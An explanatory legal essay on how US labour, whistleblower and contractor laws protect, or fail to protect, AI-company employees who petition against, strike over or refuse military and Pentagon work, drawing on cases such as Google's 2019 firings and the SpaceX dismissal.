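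In April 2025 nine of the workers also sued Google in a federal court in California. Their case, *Anderson v. Google LLC* (2025), relies partly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who oppose discrimination at work. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the protest had been unreasonable and disruptive. In September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to dismiss the Title VII claim. She wrote that whether a protest was reasonable depends heavily on the facts, and that every case Google cited had been decided at a later stage, after the parties had gathered evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) reports that she dismissed the state-law claims, although Legal Newsline's account suggests that she dismissed only some of them.

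The ruling lets the workers try to prove their case but does not hold that sit-ins are lawful. Title VII covers only their opposition to discrimination against colleagues, so employees who had occupied the same office solely to stop a military contract would have had no claim under it.

### Attacking the product in public

Technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a dispute with their employer over a new contract. While still working and drawing pay, they handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute. The station fired them. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals, calling the leaflets disloyal.

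Lawyers have argued ever since about what the decision forbids. Branscomb (1993), in *Labor, Loyalty, and the Corporate Campaign*, describes how the Board and the courts extended it from attacks on a product to many other kinds of conduct, with results that neither employers nor employees could predict. She objects that every use of Section 7 is disloyal in some sense, since even a strike, for example, is meant to hurt the employer. Knowles (2018), in *Biting the Hand that Feeds*, also thinks the Board should drop the exception and ask only whether the criticism is connected to a labour dispute.

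Under its existing test, the Board asks that question and also whether the statement was so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue that it forfeited protection. Two appeals courts have applied the test very differently. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit sided with technicians who had told a television reporter that their employer was pressing them to mislead customers. A year later the Eighth Circuit ruled against sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave and had put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. The posters stated the workers' demand plainly, but the court thought the attack on the food forfeited protection.

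AI workers who object to military use will often want to say that the model is too unreliable for it. If they tell a newspaper that the model misidentifies people in drone footage and say nothing more, their position is close to that of the Charlotte technicians. They would do better to say that they are asking for the right to decline targeting work because the model makes these errors. Even then, the sandwich-shop case suggests avoiding any statement that sounds like advice to the Pentagon not to buy the model.

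### What a union could bargain over

If staff have a recognised union, their employer must bargain with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The employer may decline to discuss anything else, and these other topics are called permissive subjects.

Very few people who build AI models in the United States have a union with this right. Establishing it can take years even for a small group, such as the writers and design analysts who work on Google products through the contractor Accenture. The NLRB certified their union election in 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026), the Board found in April 2026 that Google had illegally refused to bargain with them, and Google can now challenge that ruling in court.

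The Supreme Court sorted bargaining subjects into three groups in *First National Maintenance* (1981). Choices such as product design, advertising and financing affect employment only indirectly, and the employer need not bargain over them. Matters almost entirely between employer and employee, such as the order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules, are mandatory subjects of bargaining. The difficult cases are decisions made for business reasons that directly affect jobs. The employer must bargain over these only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

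The case is discouraging for workers who want a say over which customers their employer serves. A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a quarrel over fees and dismissed the staff who had worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of dropping the customer but not over the decision itself, even though people lost their jobs because of it.

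In *Can Workers Bargain Over Bombs?*, Wachspress, a lawyer at the Sierra Club, looks for a way to fit bargaining over an employer's customers into these categories. She concedes that no precedent supports such bargaining. She was writing after the United Auto Workers (UAW), some of whose members make military equipment, called for a ceasefire in Gaza and set up a group to study the union's economic ties to the conflict. Her proposal relies on "moral injury", a term from clinical psychology for the distress of people made to commit acts they find repugnant, or to watch such acts without intervening. Doctors and nurses used the term during the COVID-19 pandemic to describe treating patients without adequate staff or equipment.

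She argues that a company decides to build tanks for profit, but the workers assigned to them suffer real psychological harm, so the decision directly affects employment. That makes it a decision for which the Court weighs benefit against burden, rather than a pure product choice. In her view, a union that asked to end the contract would probably still lose on that test, but one that asked only for a way to opt out might win, since the company could keep its customer and give the work to somebody else.

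She anticipates the objection that courts have mostly heard such claims from pharmacists and companies unwilling to provide contraception, and that unions would strengthen those claims by making their own. She answers that a union's demand is collective, because members or their elected representatives must approve it. She also accepts that the theory would not help employees who want to change a company policy they play no personal part in, such as the Amazon workers who demanded faster cuts in carbon emissions.

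This argument is weakest on the phrase "direct impact on employment". The Court was thinking of people losing their jobs, and even then it did not require bargaining over the decision. It might well regard distress about a product as a smaller effect. A union could argue more simply that who does which task, and what happens to someone who declines, are work rules and therefore mandatory subjects of bargaining, whatever the company sells. Moral injury would then explain why the members want the rule, but the legal claim would not depend on it. This argument has not been tested for military work either, but a court would have to accept less to agree with it.

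The NLRB's guidance has no general requirement that strikes follow an impasse, and it expressly protects workers who strike without a union and so have no negotiations to exhaust. Wachspress is therefore wrong to write that strikes are lawful only if they are aimed at unfair labour practices or follow an impasse on a mandatory subject. The guidance also allows employers to permanently replace ordinary economic strikers, including workers who strike against an employer's final offer on a mandatory subject, whom Wachspress says employers may not permanently replace.

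She is right that the classification matters, though for a slightly different reason. If an opt-out is a mandatory subject, a company that refuses to discuss a union's proposal for one commits an unfair labour practice, and employees who strike over the refusal must get their jobs back. If the company discusses the proposal honestly and then says no, employees can still strike, but the company can replace them. If the opt-out is only a permissive subject, a union that holds up an agreement to force it through commits an unfair labour practice, and employees who strike in support of that can be fired. A union contract may also contain a promise not to strike while it lasts, which removes protection from most strikes over any subject.

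### Political refusals on the docks

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association told its members to stop handling cargo to or from the Soviet Union. The dockers had no complaint about their pay, conditions or employers. Two cases about the boycott reached the Supreme Court in 1982, and the union won one and lost the other.

In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals*, dockers in Florida refused to load a chemical used in fertiliser. Their employer wanted a court to order them back to work under the no-strike clause in their contract, but the Court refused. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 largely bars federal judges from issuing orders against strikes that arise from a labour dispute, and the Court held that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the stoppage was a labour dispute, even though the dockers' motive was political. The employer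 could still go to arbitration over its claim that the dockers had broken the contract.

In *Allied International*, dockers in Boston refused to unload Russian timber, and the importer sued their union for damages. The Court held unanimously that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott, in which a union puts pressure on a business that is not party to its dispute. The union's dispute was with Moscow, but the boycott hurt American companies. The Court found no exception for political boycotts in the statute and no First Amendment right to conduct one by refusing to work.

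Together, the cases suggest that a judge would be unlikely to order striking AI workers back to work, but that a union could face a claim for damages if it called a strike to make the company stop doing business with the Pentagon. In a very similar example, the NLRB's guidance says that a union may ask Employer A to stop doing business with Employer B, and A may agree, but the union may not strike to force it. Employees who join such a strike can lose their jobs. The ban applies to "labor organizations", which the NLRA defines broadly enough to cover some informal staff committees that deal with management over working conditions. A strike for an opt-out from military work avoids the problem if the opt-out is the real aim.

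### Ten engineers and a classified network

Suppose a manager at an AI company in California tells ten engineers to adapt the company's model for a classified network. The engineers have no union, none of them is a manager, and all ten object. They want the right to move to other work without penalty, and they say so in everything they write, which gives them a good claim that their purpose is legally protected.

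Engineers take the least legal risk if they sign a joint request for reassignment and keep working while they wait for an answer. The company cannot legally punish them for asking, but it can turn them down, and they are still adapting the model in the meantime. Ten private emails would be less safe than one letter, because the company could say that each engineer was acting alone.

If the ten engineers decline the task but carry on with their other projects, they are in a partial strike, and the company may discipline or fire them all. Their earlier letter does not protect the refusal, though it may help them prove that the company's stated reason is a pretext. If the company has always let engineers turn down projects they found dull, and fires them for it only after they sign a letter about the Pentagon, the letter begins to look like the real reason.

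A one-day walkout is much better protected than refusing the assignment, provided that the workers stop all work and give up the day's pay. If an engineer stays at home but answers messages about other projects, it becomes less clear whether the walkout is a full or a partial strike. The company is not allowed to punish workers for the walkout, but the next day they must still do the assignment, quit, or refuse it without protection. Walking out every week would probably count as an unprotected intermittent strike.

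An open-ended strike lets the engineers keep refusing for as long as they can live without a salary. The company may not fire them for striking, but it can hire or transfer ten other engineers to replace them permanently. The strikers would then have to wait for vacancies before returning. They have stronger protection if they strike to protest illegal conduct by the company, such as a threat to fire everyone who signed the letter. In that case, they are entitled to return when the strike ends, even if the company has to remove their replacements.

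Workers take the most risk if they hold a sit-in in the manager's office. If they stay after an order to leave, the company can very probably fire them however good their purpose is, and the police may arrest them for trespass. If they gather in the canteen, ask for a meeting and go when security tells them to, they keep a reasonable claim to protection.

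## Who is covered and what enforcement delivers

None of those ten engineers was a manager, and the company employed all of them directly. Both facts matter because the NLRA protects only "employees", which it defines narrowly. A company can fire someone outside that definition for signing a petition that their colleagues may sign safely.

### People outside the Act

The Act excludes independent contractors, meaning people in business for themselves. To decide who is one, the Board looks at how closely the company controls the work, who supplies the equipment and whether the person can in practice take on other clients. The label in the contract isn't decisive, so a freelancer who labels images for an AI company could be either an employee or a contractor. Someone on a staffing agency's payroll is an employee, although the agency and the AI company may dispute which of them is the employer.

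The Act also excludes government employees. A machine-learning researcher employed by the Pentagon has no rights under it, and it is a crime for federal employees to strike. A Google engineer who works full-time on a Pentagon contract is still protected because Google is a private employer.

The supervisor exclusion is the one most likely to apply to people at an AI laboratory. Section 2(11) lists twelve powers, including hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining, assigning work and "responsibly" directing others. A person who holds any of these powers, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight, is a supervisor if they use independent judgment on the employer's behalf. The party claiming the exclusion, usually the employer, has to prove that it applies.

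A research lead might choose the experiments for a team of eight, review their code, interview applicants and write feedback for the annual reviews. Interviewing does not make her a supervisor if a committee makes its own assessment and decides whom to hire. Her feedback makes her one only if it largely determines somebody's pay or promotion. Dividing up the work is harder to classify. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the Board held that "assigning" means giving someone a shift, a place or a significant set of duties, so asking a colleague to rerun an evaluation is not enough, but deciding who spends the next six months on the classified model may be. She "responsibly" directs the team only if her own managers can penalise her for its failures, as they can at many companies.

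On these facts the case could go either way. If she can also approve raises or put a researcher on a performance plan, she is almost certainly a supervisor, and the company could fire her for joining her team's petition. It still could not fire her for refusing to help it break the Act. The manager at the Texas Dental Association, for instance, refused to name the organisers.

The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, meaning those who use real discretion in making or carrying out company policy, even if nobody reports to them. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it placed a private university's professors in this group because they effectively decided what the university taught and to whom. The Court distinguished them from engineers and architects who lead project teams, whom the Board had treated as covered employees despite their considerable say in planning. A research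 lead who works on projects that executives have chosen is in the engineers' position. A research lead on the committee that decides which military uses the company will allow is closer to the professors.

This creates a risk for workers who want a say over contracts. If a company gave a staff council a binding vote on which customers to accept, it could argue that the council's members had become managerial employees. The risk is lower if the council only gives advice.

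### The SpaceX dismissal

The NLRA also excludes anyone covered by the Railway Labor Act (RLA), a 1926 law for railways that Congress extended to airlines in 1936. SpaceX has used this exclusion, which had previously seemed irrelevant to AI companies.

In 2022 SpaceX fired eight engineers involved in an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. They filed charges that November, and in January 2024 the NLRB issued a complaint. SpaceX sued the NLRB the next day, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and later that month also argued that the RLA covered the company. The Biden administration's General Counsel rejected the second argument. Her successors under President Trump referred the question to the National Mediation Board, which administers the RLA.

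The National Mediation Board agreed with SpaceX in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026). It reasoned that rockets cross the same airspace as airliners on their way up, and that SpaceX is a "common carrier" because it offers transport to the public. The engineers had objected that SpaceX picks its customers. The Board answered that the company's website invites anyone to email the sales department, and that a service can be open to the public even if few people can afford it.

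An NLRB regional director then dismissed the engineers' case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026). More than three years after they filed their charges, no judge had heard evidence on whether the firings were legal. The engineers are also suing SpaceX under California law for harassment and retaliation, and the company wants to move that case to private arbitration.

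The RLA lacks the NLRA's broad protection for joint action without a union, as Bloomberg notes. It also makes unionising and striking harder than the NLRA does, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Mediation Board's Memo Shifts SpaceX's Labor Landscape* (2026).

xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026, after the mediators had given their opinion, so any effect on its staff is a matter of inference. The wording of the RLA is against them, since it covers every person who "performs any work as an employee" of a carrier. On a literal reading, that would include someone who trains Grok on SpaceX's payroll.

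But the National Mediation Board notes in a footnote that a 1963 appeals-court ruling placed Pan American employees who maintained a nuclear research station outside the RLA, because their work had nothing to do with the airline's flights. The fired engineers had not claimed that their jobs were unrelated to transport, so the Board did not have to apply that ruling. Most xAI researchers could easily make that claim.

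They have a further argument if xAI remains a separate employer. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX still described xAI as a subsidiary in a May 2026 share filing. When a carrier owns a company that does not itself carry anything, the mediators have traditionally asked whether the company's staff do work that airline or railway employees usually do, and training a language model is not such work.

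xAI staff therefore probably remain under the NLRA, but they might need a long time to establish it. The mediators took almost eight months over SpaceX, and Bloomberg read the dismissal as a sign that the NLRB would avoid future cases against the company. Moving the researchers onto SpaceX's own payroll would weaken their position.

### Google's 2019 firings

The case that best shows how enforcement works for technology workers who object to a government customer began in the summer of 2019, when Google employees circulated a petition asking the company not to work for US Customs and Border Protection. On 25 November Google fired Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, saying they had searched for and shared internal information outside the scope of their jobs. In December it fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser pop-up telling colleagues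 about their right to act together. The pop-up appeared when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired that was known for helping employers resist unions.

The workers filed charges with the NLRB. The docket for one of them, *Google, LLC an Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019), gives a filing date of 5 December 2019 and lists six related cases. The General Counsel at the time was Peter Robb, a Trump appointee, and the agency took a year to issue a complaint. The agency accused Google of illegally firing Berland and Spiers but rejected the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman.

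That division fits the purpose test. Berland had been organising against Google's hiring of IRI, and Spiers's pop-up concerned the same firm, so both were addressing how Google treated its own staff. The other three were known mainly for opposing one of Google's customers.

President Biden dismissed Robb on his first day in office. In 2021 the acting General Counsel, Peter Ohr, reversed the decision on the remaining three workers, and the agency added them to the case. The facts of what they did in 2019 were the same, but their claims could now be heard because Ohr read the Act more broadly than Robb had.

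The trial opened in August 2021 and soon stalled over documents. Google had run a campaign against unionisation called Project Vivian, which one of its employment lawyers described as an effort to convince employees "that unions suck". The workers' side demanded the records, including exchanges with IRI. Google said many of them were confidential legal advice, and that the case was about data security breaches and had nothing to do with unions. The judge, Paul Bogas, rejected much of the confidentiality claim. He reasoned that a company cannot treat the first signs of organising as a lawsuit and then withhold its whole response as legal work. One set of messages discussed having an outsider publish an article opposing unions at technology companies, with no visible link to Google.

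The judge issued eight orders between November 2021 and 19 March 2022, according to the docket. The case settled that month, nearly 28 months after the first four firings. The order to hand over the Vivian papers may have given Google more reason to settle than the prospect of back pay did, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

Neither the judge nor the Board decided whether the Act protected the border petition, so Ohr's view remained a prosecutor's opinion. The Division of Advice was therefore free to take a narrower view in the Microsoft memorandum four years later.

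### What a worker can win

If the Board finds that an employer illegally fired someone, it normally orders the employer to offer the job back, pay lost wages with interest, remove the dismissal from its files and post a notice promising not to do it again. It cannot fine the employer or award punitive damages, because the Supreme Court has held since *Republic Steel* (1940) that the Act exists to repair harm, not to punish. The Board also does not compensate for distress.

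The Board also deducts what the worker earned elsewhere, and a worwho makes no reasonable effort to find another job can lose back pay. If a company illegally fires an engineer on $400,000 a year, who finds a job at $380,000 after three months, and the case takes 28 months, as Google's did, the company owes $100,000 for the first three months and about $42,000 for the other 25, plus interest and any lost benefits. If the new job pays more, the engineer gets only the first $100,000 or so. AI researchers whom rivals want to hire can therefore win their case and receive very little. A company with a Pentagon contract worth hundreds of millions has no financial reason to fear a back-pay order.

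Since 2022 the Board has also ordered employers to cover other financial losses that a firing directly causes, such as the cost of replacing health insurance. Appeals courts disagree about whether the Board has the power to do this. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that raised the question, as Law360's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Macy's Petition In Lockout Dispute With NLRB, Union* (2026) reports.

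Delay reduces the value of reinstatement even more than the value of back pay. Microsoft fired its two protest organisers in October 2024, and the prosecutors took until July 2026 to decide against bringing a case. In the Home Depot case, almost five years passed between Caro Linda Bo's resignation and the appeals court's ruling. If AI workers waited that long for reinstatement, the product they objected to might already have been in military use for years.

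The Board can ask a federal judge to order an employer to reinstate a worker temporarily while a case continues, but it seldom does. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made these orders harder to get by requiring the Board to meet the same strict test as anyone else seeking an emergency injunction.

### Whether the Board can act

The Board needs three members to decide cases, and for eleven months of 2025 it had too few, according to Proskauer (2026). Regional offices could still investigate and judges could still hold hearings, but if an employer lost before a judge and appealed, the Board could not rule on the appeal.

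The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) now has four members and one vacancy. Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026) lists three Republicans: the chairman, James Murphy, whose term runs to December 2027; Scott Mayer, formerly Boeing's chief labour lawyer, whose term runs to December 2029; and James Macy, who joined in August 2026. According to the NLRB's *David M. Prouty Sworn in for Second Term as Board Member* (2026), Macy's term ends in August 2030 and that of the one Democrat, David Prouty, ends in August 2031. By custom, the Board overturns precedent only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. They first used them in September, in the ruling on workers' outbursts.

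Those terms are less secure than they used to be. The NLRA allows the President to remove an NLRB member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 without alleging either. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision formally concerned only that commission but leaves NLRB members' protection on "precarious legal footing". Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Court declined to hear Wilcox's case in October. That left in place an appeals-court ruling that allowed her removal.

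In practice, a President can therefore dismiss Board members over their decisions. This matters especially for protests against military work, because the President also commands the Pentagon. A member who voted to protect staff opposing a classified contract could lose their job for it.

Employers have used the same constitutional argument to stop cases against them, saying they should not have to stand trial before officials whom the President cannot freely remove. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld orders freezing three NLRB cases, including the one against SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Keeps Labor Board Case Frozen With Fifth Circuit Win* concluded that companies that sued there seemed certain to get such orders. SpaceX got its order even though the fired engineers had worked in California, so other AI companies with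 operations in Texas might try the same route. Six other appeals courts have rejected the Fifth Circuit's approach or strongly implied that they would, according to Proskauer's *Off the Rails* (2025).

The agency no longer defends its members' job protection, and in March 2026 it asked a court to strike down that protection and keep the rest of the Act in force. Two federal judges in Texas have since disagreed about whether a court can do this, as Proskauer's *Texas Court Clash* (2026) describes. In May, Judge Mark Pittman held that the defect involved several connected statutes and that a court could not fix it without rewriting them. He permanently blocked a case against Findhelp, a company accused of firing union organisers. In July, Judge Amos Mazzant struck down the job protections of both Board members and the agency's judges, and let the case before him proceed.

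The Fifth Circuit has not yet chosen between Mazzant's and Pittman's positions. In June it dismissed SpaceX's appeal, which could have settled the question, because the NLRB had already dropped the charges. If the court follows Mazzant, employers will lose one way to stop cases, and workers will be able to bring them before a Board whose members the President can fire at will. If it follows Pittman, a worker whose employer can sue in Texas may get no hearing.

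## Whistleblower law and the right to refuse an unlawful order

Workers can use whistleblower laws without going through the Board. A complaint usually goes to an inspector general, a labour agency or a court, and a worker can make one alone. These laws generally cover supervisors too, so a research lead whom the NLRA excludes can still use them. SpaceX's rocket engineers can also use them.

Each whistleblower law protects only reports of certain wrongs or dangers, made to certain recipients. A worker who tells the company that it should not sell to the Pentagon has expressed an opinion and has not reported any of those wrongs or dangers. Most of these laws also protect only the report, so an engineer who reports fraud and then refuses her assignment may be protected only for the report.

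### Reports about a Pentagon contract

The most relevant federal statute is Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers employees of companies that hold Pentagon or NASA contracts, subcontracts or grants. It protects those who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of the Pentagon's money, an abuse of authority, a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to the contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A worker whose reasonable belief turns out to be mistaken is still protected.

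The report must go to someone on the statute's list:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress
- a Pentagon or NASA employee who oversees or manages the contract
- an authorised law-enforcement official
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct

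This law protects an engineer who sends worrying test results to her company's compliance office, but not one who sends them to a newspaper, because journalists are not on the list. A petition to the chief executive might count as a report if it set out evidence of a listed wrong, but a petition that says only "End the contract" does not contain such evidence.

A worker who suffers reprisals has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate the worker and pay legal costs and compensatory damages, including lost wages. If the agency refuses, or has not ruled within 210 days of the complaint, the worker can usually sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Under the NLRA, by contrast, a prosecutor's refusal to proceed ends the case. The worker has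 to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway.

The statute bars a company from punishing a whistleblower even if a Pentagon official requests it, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official has the authority to issue.

It is also unclear whether the law covers every AI deal. The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created so that companies could avoid many of the usual procurement rules. The Pentagon used one in June 2025 for a $200 million award to OpenAI. Section 4701 mentions contracts and grants but not other transactions, so a company with such an agreement could argue that the section does not protect its employees. A worker could reply that the agreement is a contract in the ordinary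 sense, and that Congress wanted to protect people who report fraud against the Pentagon whatever form the agreement takes.

Section 4712 of Title 41 gives much the same protection to employees of contractors for other federal agencies. It covers reports of similar wrongs to similar recipients, and employees file complaints with the agency's inspector general. It could have protected the Google employees who opposed work for Customs and Border Protection in 2019 if they had reported fraud in such a contract, but not for objecting to the customer.

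The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the government, offers a stronger remedy in fewer cases. It protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop false claims for payment, and a worker who wins is entitled to reinstatement, twice the lost pay, interest and legal costs. The engineer in the earlier example, who lost about $142,000 over 28 months, would receive about $284,000 if the court deducted her new salary before doubling. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

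### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to employers of every kind. It protects an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The employee may report to a government or law-enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employer that retaliates can owe damages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. As under the contractor statute, the worker needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, and the burden of proof then moves to the employer.

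The same section already bars employers from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a statute, rule or regulation. This goes further than *Tameny*, the California court decision on employees fired for refusing to do something illegal, because the protection is in a statute and also covers punishments short of dismissal.

The right to refuse is riskier to use than the right to report. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that an employee who relies on the refusal clause must show that the activity would have broken the law, not just that she reasonably believed it would. An engineer who is unsure whether an order is legal is therefore safer reporting her doubts than refusing the order.

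Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from disciplining someone who discloses trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly fills this gap. It gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not to people who publish the secret.

### SB 53 and lawful government activity

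California also has a law written for AI companies, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as losing control of a model in a way that causes injury. They probably cover a member of a safety evaluation team but not an engineer who adapts a model for a classified network, even if the engineer knows more about the model's military use.

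Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate. The report must concern a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". Employees who suffer retaliation can ask a court for an order against the company and recover their legal fees. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

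SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

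Because of that exclusion, SB 53 does not cover most objections to military work. If a lawful AI-assisted strike kills 60 people, the danger of another one is not a catastrophic risk under the act. If the strike is unlawful, the exclusion does not apply, but the employee must still show that the strike fits one of the listed categories, which would be hard if an officer had properly reviewed the target. The exclusion might matter less to an employee who reports that the company is failing to keep control of a model it runs for the Pentagon, because that failure is arguably the company's activity and not the government's.

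### The bill that would protect refusal

Sections 4701 and 4712 protect reports but do not expressly protect an employee who refuses an unlawful order. Some industry-specific federal laws do. The Energy Reorganization Act, for example, protects employees of certain Energy Department contractors who refuse to break nuclear-energy law. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, a bipartisan bill, would add a general right to refuse under both defence and civilian contracts. The Senate's text (Congressional Record, 2026) would bar companies from punishing someone for refusing an order that would require that person to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant.

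Each part of that wording limits the right. There has to be an order, so the right does not cover a worker who declines to volunteer for a project. The order has to require the worker to break the law, and an engineer who improves a model usually breaks no law herself, even if a soldier later uses it to commit a crime. The law must also relate to the contract. The clause on reports requires only a reasonable belief, but the clause on refusals does not mention belief, so a court might follow the California approach and protect only workers who turn out to be right.

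Among its smaller changes, the bill would protect contractors themselves as well as their employees, and would stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep these cases out of court. It would also remove executive-branch officials' authority to request reprisals, which would end the exception for reprisals that officials direct.

Congress has come close to enacting it. The Senate passed one version, S. 874, on 29 April 2026, and according to Congress Docket's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* the House had held it without further action since 4 May. That version may have contained a drafting mistake. The committee-approved text, the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), would have replaced the wrong paragraph of Section 4701. It would have deleted the rule on the burden of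 proof, which helps workers, when the intended target was evidently the next paragraph, on waiving rights. On 21 May the Senate passed a second version, S. 4631, with the correct paragraph number, possibly to fix the error.

The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). It then took up the Senate's second version on 30 November. Representative Glenn Grothman, presenting the bill, said an inspector general had found that a lack of protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. The bill won the voice vote, but Grothman objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

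On 2 December the House passed S. 4631 with an amendment, which sent it back to the Senate, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026) reports. The bill is not yet law, because the two chambers must still agree on one text and the President must sign it. If the current Congress does not finish the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses.

The versions differ on intelligence work, which matters for military AI. The Senate's text would repeal Section 4701's exception for such work and expressly cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), the July text of H.R. 5578, has the same right to refuse but keeps the exception. The House may have restored the exception when it amended the Senate's bill in December, but the published account of the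 vote does not describe the amendment.

Congress could instead put the same language into the annual defence authorisation act, a large bill that often includes smaller ones. Congress still had work to do on that act in early November, according to Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026). The separate vote in December suggests that the whistleblower bill's supporters were not counting on the defence act, though they may have been pursuing both.

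### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a co-sponsor of S. 874, introduced a broader bill for the AI industry, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792). It would protect employees and independent contractors, whether or not their employer works for the government. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, among others.

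A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not make workers sign these rights away.

As introduced, the bill does not exclude lawful government activity, as SB 53 does. An engineer could therefore report that a targeting model confuses ambulances with military trucks, and argue that the company is ignoring a specific danger to public safety, even if no law forbids the Pentagon from using the model. The company might reply that "public safety" means the safety of people in the United States. The bill would do little for someone who thinks the model works well but should not exist. It is also written to protect workers who report problems rather than those who refuse to do the work.

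When Grassley introduced the bill, the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill gives no legal protection unless Congress enacts it, so anyone thinking of relying on it should first check whether that has happened.

### Classified work

Giving classified information to someone not authorised to receive it can be a crime, and a worker's good motives are not a defence. Whistleblower statutes do not change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) describes the protections as applying to people who follow the rules for safeguarding such information. Members of Congress are on the list in Section 4701, for example, but an engineer still may not email a secret targeting report to a congressional office.

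Section 4701 can protect workers on classified contracts. An engineer who works on a secret logistics system for the Army, for example, is protected if she makes her disclosure through a lawful channel. But the statute does not protect an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor who discloses information that relates to the agency's activities or that she learned while working for the agency.

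Several intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, so this exception could remove a large share of military AI from the law's protection. One of them, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over part of Project Maven in 2023. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements also list intelligence among their main uses. If two engineers at the same company reported the same fault in the same model, Section 4701 would protect only the one whose customer was outside the intelligence agencies.

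The other engineer would have to rely on a separate law, Section 3234 of Title 50, which Congress extended to contractors' employees in 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts* shows that it forbids reprisals for a "lawful disclosure" to recipients such as the Director, the relevant inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. It covers wrongs similar to those in Section 4701 but does not give the worker a clear right to a jury trial. It also leaves enforcement to the President, so an engineer who reports misconduct by the administration would depend on that administration to protect her.

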